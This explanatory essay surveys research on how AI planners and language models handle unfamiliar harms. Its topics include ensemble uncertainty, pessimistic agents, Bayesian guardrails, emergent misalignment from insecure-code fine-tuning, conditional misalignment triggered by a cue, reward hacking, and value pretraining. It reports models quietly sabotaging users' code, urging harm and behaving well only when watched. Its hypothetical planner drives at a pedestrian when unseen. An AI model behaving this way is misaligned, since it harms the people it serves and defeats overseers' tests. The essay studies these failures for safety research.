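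$$\mu(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat f_m(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

The mean $\mu$ is the prediction and $u$ measures the disagreement. The square root of $u$, the standard deviation, is in seconds, so it is easier to add to a cost.

Suppose five networks predict 10, 9, 30, 12 and 6 seconds for driving straight at an occupied walkway, and all five predict 14 seconds for a detour. A planner that uses only the mean drives at the pedestrian, because the mean of 13.4 seconds is lower than 14. If the planner adds one standard deviation to each mean, the score for driving straight rises to 21.9 while the detour's stays at 14, so it takes the detour.

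| Predictions for driving straight (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | Sum | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 30, 12, 6 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 21.9 | Round |
| 10, 9, 10, 12, 6 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 11.4 | Straight |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | Straight |

The pedestrian's safety depends on the one network that predicted 30 seconds. If it had predicted 10, the planner would have driven straight. If all five networks predict 10, there is no penalty. Such a shared prediction is quite possible, because networks of the same design trained on the same log tend to extrapolate in the same way.

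The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the harm. It comes from differences between the five networks' predictions of driving time, and none of them predicted an injury. If a broken-down truck made the detour take two minutes, the planner would drive at the pedestrian, because 21.9 seconds is less than 120.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations, therefore treats disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not as an alarm that catches every unfamiliar situation. An alternative is to train a network to compress and rebuild normal inputs, and to raise an alarm when it rebuilds an input badly. However, a powerful network sometimes rebuilds unfamiliar inputs well too.

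*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses ensembles of five or ten networks to keep robots out of unfamiliar situations, and separates uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. If all five forklift networks predicted a 50% chance of injury, the outcome of any one trip would be uncertain, but their predictions of the risk would agree. The planner wouldn't need a penalty for ignorance, because the trip's expected cost would already be about 5,010 seconds.

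### Safe behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism can protect people even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, often replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better and stayed upright longer than the agents that had produced the data, although those rewards encouraged neither.

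A sufficiently pessimistic learner treats leaving its data as the worst thing that can happen. Li and colleagues prove that it behaves as if it were maximizing reward under the constraint of staying within its data. They also prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe way of acting stays within them, the learner visits only safe states with high probability.

A log of normal events therefore helps a pessimistic planner, because harmful states lie outside it. In a test on a safety benchmark, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step that had incurred a cost and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. These algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised methods, which were given all the data and the cost limit. Costs were low except in one group of tasks, where the specialised methods also struggled.

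The point at which a recording stops affects what the learner treats as dangerous. In the hopping data, recording stopped when the robot fell, so bad runs were short, and the learner took a short run as a sign of danger. A warehouse log that stopped whenever a supervisor hit the emergency brake would have the same effect. If the log continued after each near miss, the planner would learn that heading for an occupied walkway is familiar behavior.

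Varied data weakened the protection, because the agents needed a good reward to tell which of the many behaviours in the data was best, and those with wrong rewards did worse. Staying close to safe data also doesn't guarantee safety later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models with more conservative offline training did more reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure) once training continued online.

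### Planning for the worst plausible world

Another way to be pessimistic is to take several theories of the world seriously and plan for the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an ideal agent that ranks its world models by probability and keeps the likeliest ones until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the way of acting, $\pi$, whose value $V$ is highest in the worst of the models it kept:

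$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The planner that drove at the pedestrian gave the dangerous world a probability of 1 in 10,000. If an agent has the same beliefs and $\beta$ is 0.99, the harmless world's probability of 0.9999 is enough on its own, so the agent also drives straight. If $\beta$ is 0.99995, the agent has to include both worlds. The worst case for driving straight is then 5,010 seconds, so it goes around the pedestrian.

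When even the best plan is worthless in the worst case, the agent hands the decision to a mentor, such as a warehouse supervisor. It also does this at random times when it thinks the mentor might do much better. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ (within a broad mathematical class), there is a twin of the true world in which everything is the same until $E$ happens and reward is zero ever after. The data can't rule the twin out. For the reward-seeking system that exploited an imitator, such a twin was a loophole, but here it is a reason to hold back, because a pessimistic agent that keeps the twin in mind won't cause $E$. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

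$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true world and $c_E$ is the twin's initial weight relative to it. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.99999 gives at least 99%. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or even know that it is bad. The guarantee is expensive, though. Running the agent is infeasible unless its set of models is very simple, and it avoids good events that have never happened along with the bad ones.

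Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the idea to a guardrail that vetoes individual acts. They compare it to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. A vote could go against that person, whereas the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be below the right one. As real theories aren't equally plausible, the guardrail can look for the theory that is both plausible and alarming:

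$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau).$$

Here $D$ is the data, $x$ is the act in its situation and $H=1$ means harm. For the planner above, the harmless world scores $0.9999\times 0$ and the dangerous one scores $0.0001\times 0.5$. The guardrail therefore uses the dangerous world's estimate, a 50% chance of harm, and blocks the act. Averaging over the two worlds would have given an estimate of 0.005%, low enough to pass a 1% limit.

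Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate eventually bounds the true probability of harm, but the proof assumes that different theories predict different data, and the two warehouse worlds predict identical logs. Another of their theorems doesn't need this assumption. It covers a guardrail that keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never drops the true theory. If the dangerous world is the true one and starts at a probability of 1 in 10,000, $\alpha$ must be below 0.000005 for the theorem to guarantee 95% confidence of keeping it.

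They tested the guardrails in a game with ten possible acts, where an explosion killed the agent if a reward exceeded a threshold. The highest-reward acts were therefore often the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 moves, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few acts and the agent often died.

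### Permitted effects and familiar circumstances

Designers can also list only what a system may do. TurnTrout, a pseudonymous researcher, called this whitelisting in the 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent tracks what it believes each object to be and receives a penalty when an act changes those beliefs in a way the list doesn't allow. A warehouse whitelist might allow a full rack to become an empty one. It wouldn't mention a walking person becoming an injured one, so the planner would avoid that change even without a model of why it is bad. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases on the way to its goal, while the whitelisting agent caused no side effects at moderate levels of sensor noise.

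The method needs a world model that predicts the change. If the model predicts by default that people stay as they are, as the rule learners with the frame assumption did, nothing triggers the penalty. TurnTrout also notes that it is hard to tell an object that leaves the camera's view from one that ceases to exist, which matters for video models that make a van vanish just before impact. An agent may also become "clingy" and stop people from causing changes that the list doesn't allow.

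Unlike whitelisting, which restricts an act's effects, safe action-model learning restricts when the act is available. Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*, study planners that learn from records of successful plans. Every act in these records worked, so the planner has to learn the conditions for an act without seeing any failures. Their algorithm allows an act only in situations that lie between recorded ones. In cases where the older rule learners assumed that nothing would change, this algorithm makes the act unavailable.

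Suppose the log records how far away the nearest person was on each straight crossing, and the distances range from 3 to 40 metres. The planner is then allowed to cross when the nearest person is 10 metres away, even if that exact distance never occurred. It is not allowed to cross at 1 metre or at 50 metres, although crossing at 50 metres is obviously safe.

The guarantee holds only if the true conditions have no gaps. Suppose the log recorded positions instead, with people always at least 3 metres to the left of the forklift's path (−3 or below) or to the right (3 or above). Zero lies between −3 and 3, so the algorithm would allow the forklift to drive straight at a person. Mordoch and colleagues cite a proof that no method can safely learn either-or conditions like this from successes alone, so someone has to choose the right description beforehand. When its assumptions held, the algorithm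 needed fewer than 60 recorded plans to solve most of the problems in two standard benchmarks.

People can also tell a system which effects they dislike. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because its model leaves out that they mind. In the researchers' own method, the system turns such feedback into a penalty and reduces it as far as possible without exceeding a set amount of slack in its main task. The warehouse planner could take the detour if it were allowed 5 seconds of slack, but would have to drive straight if it were allowed only 3.

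The survey therefore describes the method as unsuitable for safety-critical harm. It adds that feedback is expensive to collect and may arrive late or reflect people's biases. With a forklift, feedback that arrives after the act is too late to prevent the harm.

### What caution costs

Most unfamiliar acts are harmless, and a cautious system rejects many of them. If each unfamiliar act would save 4 seconds, as driving straight does, refusing them all is worthwhile only when at least 1 in 1,250 is as dangerous as driving at a pedestrian. False alarms in driving similarly waste time, as when the accident-trained model braked before the dummy had moved.

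Caution also stops a system from learning that an act is safe. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) reports that the pessimism that keeps a system safe at first "severely paralyzes" its later exploration. A fallback can reduce this problem. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a real race car started from a policy trained on old data and gathered about ten minutes of new driving. It came close to the best performance and stayed within its safety limit throughout. Less pessimism improved performance, which the paper describes as an inherent trade-off.

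A more selective system would sort unfamiliar acts into good and bad, but this requires a reliable world model. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) presents such a system. With a poorly trained world model, it could do worse on one dataset than a version that didn't sort at all. Sorting is least reliable where caution matters most, because those are the acts the model has the least information about.

Sometimes no cautious choice exists. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a case with two possible answers, where only the first is acceptable under one plausible theory and only the second under another, so pessimism rules out both. A forklift planner would face the same problem if builders had rearranged the warehouse overnight and either route might have people on it. It could stop and ask someone, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does, but a car on a motorway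 can't always stop safely.

Pessimism also fails when a model is wrong and confident. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises a language model's answers when they look atypical, because the system that scores them is reliable only on typical answers. A harmful answer that looks typical gets no penalty, just as the forklift gets none when five networks agree on 10 seconds.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop the guardrail further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their system learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and withholds an answer when the predicted risk of harm exceeds the risk of staying silent by a set margin. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. Their theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, and they leave open whether a finite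 dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

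## From knowing a cost to counting it as a reason

The forklift planner can predict an injury correctly and still drive at the pedestrian if its score counts only time. Step 1 of the argument, that a model judges an act by the consequences it predicts, is therefore too simple, because a planner judges an act only by the predicted consequences that its score counts.

Let $p$ be the predicted chance of injury and $w$ the number of seconds that the score adds for one. The planner goes round when

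$$10+p\,w>14,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\,w>4.$$

At the true risk of $p = 0.5$, any weight $w$ above 8 seconds is enough. At 0.06, the estimate inferred from pallets and falls, the weight has to exceed 67 seconds. The company's 10,000 seconds is far above both thresholds. But if either $p$ or $w$ is zero, no value of the other will help. Better data can raise $p$, but $w$ has to come from another source.

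A system can also avoid harm without predicting any consequence, as the imitator does. A planner with a rule against entering an occupied walkway will go around the walkway regardless of what it predicts would happen there. Such a rule works even when the planner wrongly estimates $p$ as zero, but it covers only the acts it specifies.

### Goals that leave things out

Even a well-meaning company can leave $w$ out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, explain why this may happen more often with learned models. People who wrote planning models by hand usually wrote the goal at the same time, so they knew what the model covered. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may know little about what the model covers. The paper lists six ways the goal can end up incomplete, and the table applies them to the warehouse.

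| Cause | Warehouse version |
|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of the side effect | The manager asks for fast deliveries and forgets the walkway |
| Somebody misreads a term in the model | The manager forbids "contact", which in this model covers only racks |
| Nobody knows that the model has the term | The model tracks injuries, but the manager is unaware of it |
| The model has no such term | The model tracks only trucks and pallets |
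| The model wrongly rules the side effect out | The model predicts that people always step aside |
| Somebody expects common sense | The manager assumes that a machine needs no telling not to hit people |

Only a missing term and a wrong prediction are gaps in what the model has learned. In the other four cases, the model might predict the injury accurately while the goal doesn't count it.

Klassen and colleagues also point out that a learned model built for many tasks may track far more than any one goal involves, and that a planner could use that detail to notice side effects. In a small world they built by hand, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal is only to reach the factory, but the model records which squares have oil on them. A planner can use this to look for a plan that blocks as few of the animals' goals as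 possible, and it does better by cleaning up a few squares on the way. A cruder method is to change as few facts about the world as possible.

Both methods would favour the warehouse detour, because an injured pedestrian is a changed fact and one who can't walk can't reach the canteen. But a planner that counts changed facts gives a broken leg the same weight as a moved pallet, and one that counts blocked goals gives it the same weight as a locked canteen door. The paper calls for research and takes its examples from hand-built models, so it leaves open whether learned models will contain the right detail.

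### The planner's costs and the victim's

Hitting a pedestrian may set back the planner's own goals, since the collision may delay the delivery, damage the truck or lead the company to switch the system off. Avoiding these setbacks can keep the pedestrian safe for a while, but they aren't the harm to the pedestrian, and a collision can injure someone without causing any of them.

For example, suppose the score counts only time, and a collision stops the truck for ten minutes if anyone sees it. In the daytime, when somebody always sees it, driving straight has an expected delay of 300 seconds, so the planner goes round. On a night shift, when the chance of a witness is 1 in 100, the expected delay is 3 seconds. Driving straight then takes an expected 13 seconds in total, against 14 for going round, so the planner drives at the pedestrian, even though the injury would be just as bad as in the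 daytime.

The routes by which a missing cost might reach a model differ in which of these they can supply.

| Route | Delay, repairs or punishment | Harm to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the log | Perhaps, if the log contains similar delays | No |
| Combining known facts | Yes, if the data show what collisions do to a schedule | Predicts the injury but not its weight |
| Watching what others avoid | Yes, mixed in with everything else the drivers cared about | Only as far as the drivers cared, and not separately |
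| Reading text | Yes | Yes, including how people judge it, but not how much the system should care |
| Caution about the unfamiliar | No | No, only a penalty for unfamiliarity |

Watching the drivers is unusual because it gives the planner a weight directly, although that weight may be as low as 15.5 seconds. Text describes the harm in detail, but a planner need not act on that description.

### Does understanding a rule bring a motive to follow it?

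In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that knowing a cost does not make an AI count it as a reason. They point out that ChatGPT seems to understand that psychotic people should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has talked such people out of their medication and encouraged their delusions. They compare this to sociopaths, who won't start to care no matter how many ethics lectures they hear, and to people who learn about evolution without feeling any urge to donate to every sperm bank.

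These examples show that a system can understand a cost without being motivated to avoid it, and the argument about the planner with the wrong score depends only on that possibility. They don't show how often this happens in systems that learn from people. The ChatGPT case is also ambiguous, since the model may not have recognised that the user was psychotic.

Others expect training on human data to instil something like human restraint. People pursue their goals within limits they rarely state, such as not murdering anyone, and a model trained on human behaviour and writing might learn those limits along with the goals. On this view, existing systems stay reassuringly close to what their designers wanted even when they misbehave, since a chatbot that is rude when provoked has still learned something recognisably human.

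Sceptics reply that having facts about people in the data doesn't explain why a system would act like one. The defenders can answer that a language model does more than collect facts, because its training rewards it for continuing text as the human writer would, which is close to impersonation. The sceptics' best response, I think, is

 that a system need not want whatever its training rewarded. Human brains constantly learn to predict the next sight and sound, yet few people live for accurate prediction.

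Both sides can agree that the model has learned what an injury is. They disagree about whether learning what people do also determines how the system itself behaves, and whether any such effect lasts through further training. Human text depicts murderers as well as careful drivers, so even a model that imitated people perfectly could imitate a murderer.

### A model that gives verdicts

Delphi is a language model that gives verdicts on acts, such as "it's rude" or "it's okay", without having to predict their outcomes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans.

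Delphi matched people's judgements on 92.8% of situations it was not trained on, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. With only 0.1% of the training examples it reached 86.9%, so most of the ability came from the underlying model, which had learned from general text and common-sense questions. Delphi also handled new combinations, judging that killing a bear is wrong, killing one to save a child is okay, and killing one to please a child is wrong. In 259 situations written to test this, adding context always moved its verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched only 74.5% of the time.

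Delphi's failures suggest that it learned which wordings go with which verdicts better than it learned why people reach those verdicts. Jiang and colleagues write that it could make mistakes people rarely make on questions such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". They also asked it whether 213 groups of people have each of 38 human rights, and it denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for groups such as the poor and the homeless. When they asked whether the groups *should* have the rights, it denied them in 0.2% of cases. Its verdicts were also less reliable across cultures. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

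In one fix for Delphi, the researchers combined its verdicts with rules such as "do not kill" and with a second model that infers what an event is likely to involve, including its consequences. This improved accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged questions that people had used to get wrong answers from Delphi, but reduced it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

Delphi is evidence against the claim that judging an act requires predicting its consequences. It doesn't settle the dispute over motives, because it doesn't choose actions. Its verdict becomes a reason only when another program uses it, as when Jiang and colleagues used its verdicts to select the most considerate of several candidate sentences for a story. The warehouse planner could likewise discard any route that Delphi labeled wrong, but only if an engineer connected the two.

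### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on further training show more directly that a model's conduct can change while its knowledge stays much the same. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they expected, but it also changed in conversations unrelated to code. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who complained of boredom try expired medicines.

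The model gave misaligned answers to a set of eight open questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. A language model scored the answers, and a similar check removed incoherent ones. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The code had the same flaws and could do the same damage whether or not the user had asked for it, but without the request, the exchange implied that the assistant was quietly sabotaging a customer. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples.

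The 6,000 coding exercises would not have taught the model that hired killers are harmless, so the fine-tuned model very probably still knew that they aren't. Yet it advised one user to consider hiring one. It also still usually refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but their behavior showed no comparable change elsewhere. Refusing harmful requests and not volunteering harmful advice are evidently separate habits.

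The effect doesn't depend on code. The researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of the lists. It became misaligned too, most strongly when the question's format resembled the lists. The effect also doesn't depend on safety training, since a model that had only been pretrained became misaligned as well.

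### Where the change comes from

Several 2026 papers suggest that fine-tuning brings out something the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, and the answers became more coherent. Adding the same directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

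This fits the view that a model trained on text about both murderers and careful drivers can write as either. The harmful examples would then mostly teach it which character to play, and would teach it little about harm.

The size of the effect is less certain than the original figures suggest. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 test items. They kept only questions from outside the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after, its shift is

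$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5, the same as a rise from 0 to 50%, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also scored 6.7 points lower on capability tests. Qwen's shift may be small because the fine-tuning method barely reached parts of its unusual design.

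The insecure-code dataset is a useful check on the original result. On average across these eight models, it produced a rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but moved the discrimination score by 0.18. A short list of questions can miss a change that a longer test detects, and it can make one striking model look typical.

Removing the problem is harder than measuring it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on good conversations afterwards, and adding training prompts that explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. After each one, a model could behave well on standard questions but still misbehave when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. A warehouse manager who tested such a system only in the daytime might never see a cue that appears only at night.

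### Good conduct can spread too

If the effects of narrow bad training spread, the effects of narrow good training might too. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, by 9.1 points on average, and significantly worse on three.

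In a stricter version, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, including ones about deception and cheating on programming tasks. The broader version also held up better when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, found a similar spread in a much smaller model and compared different moral theories. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time. They trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts, with answers revised to fit one of four written sets of principles. Even the least successful version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general test.

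One model was trained on principles for judging acts by their consequences, and another on principles for following duties whatever the consequences. Each came to endorse statements typical of its own theory, even though its training had covered only one category of harm. Neither theory clearly generalised better. After training on harassment alone, the consequence-based model was the safest overall, but the duty-based model did better on the held-out category of misinformation. So a model that learned to follow rules can apply them to new cases about as well as a model that learned to weigh outcomes.

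How strengthening one trait will affect others is hard to predict. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time and measured the effect on all the others. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests and more punitive. The best predictor of these side effects was the result of the same experiment on a different model, with a correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35.

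All of these models had already been trained on enormous amounts of human text, which gave them the characters and habits that a little more training could bring out. A planner trained only on forklift trips has learned none of these, so training it to be careful with pallets gives no reason to expect that it will care about people.

### Teaching knowledge and values together

If fine-tuning can so easily change how a model behaves, values that developers add at the end of training may be too shallow. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose teaching values from the first token, so that a model's skills become hard to separate from them. They would have existing language models rewrite the training text in five ways:

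- Everything reaches the model from the viewpoint of a single "I". The text of *Moby Dick*, for instance, would begin with a remark that "I" am reading it today.
- Facts come with an experience attached, such as learning about forestry from a grandfather who also talks about looking after the land.
- The "I" takes part in conversations as a student, friend or relative.
- The material runs from simple ideas to hard moral dilemmas, not in random order.
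- The text reflects a chosen set of values throughout.

The warehouse log might then read "I went round because Ana was on the walkway and I could have broken her legs", where the original had only a route and a time. The rewritten entry adds the missing fact and presents it as the reason for the act.

Aydin and colleagues admit that someone has to choose the values, that customers may want a neutral model they can adapt, and that rewriting so much text would be a huge job. They report no experiments. Minder and colleagues came closest to the proposal by inserting short first-person reflections during pretraining, which improved choices in unfamiliar dilemmas.

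*Alignment Pretraining* sharply reduced bad choices by adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training text, but this did not make the model resistant to later training. When the researchers fine-tuned four differently pretrained models on three harmful datasets, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the added stories. This counts against model raising but doesn't refute it, because the stories made up about 1% of the training text and the rest was unchanged.

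### Acts that no human could have committed

Some harms have no precedent because nobody has been able to cause them. For example, no one has ever been able to kill everyone on Earth, so we can't infer what people think of doing it from the fact that they haven't, and a model that imitates people has no example to follow.

Nobody would be left to penalise such an act afterwards, but designers can attach a penalty to the predicted outcome in advance. The warehouse company's 10,000-second penalty applies to the first injury as much as to the hundredth. The harder problem is whether a limit that a model learned under supervision, on small matters, still holds when the stakes and opportunities are unlike anything in training. The models that behaved well until a cue appeared are a reason to doubt that it does.

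If a machine crushes feet in a way nobody has thought of, the injury is still a familiar one, and a model that can predict it can apply what people already think about injuries. If the harm itself is of a new kind, people may have no settled opinion for the model to apply.

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong invents a case of this sort. An AI runs a company and has learned from examples of good and bad business decisions. It starts producing companion teddy bears that are semi-sentient and grown partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans them and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only bears in existence. As the AI had planned, the bears bring them prestige, listen supportively and manage their digital media accounts very well. Armstrong chose the details so that most readers would be unsure what to think. He argues that people judge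 such cases by analogy, for example with pets or servants, and that their judgment can depend on which analogy comes to mind first.

Armstrong thinks that people who extrapolate badly tend towards active evil, and that AI systems tend towards lethal indifference. A commenter objected that a system which knows how people judge an act and does it anyway should be called evil rather than indifferent. Whichever word is right, better predictions can help a system that doesn't know the consequences of its actions, but one that is indifferent to them needs a different objective.

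Neither remedy is enough for the teddy bear case. Delphi will give a verdict on almost anything, and Nautilus reported in *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* that it rated becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". These answers extend the opinions of the people who supplied its training data to questions few of them had considered. If people haven't yet decided whether making the teddy bears would be wrong, a model can predict what they might say, but their past judgements can't show whether the prediction is right.
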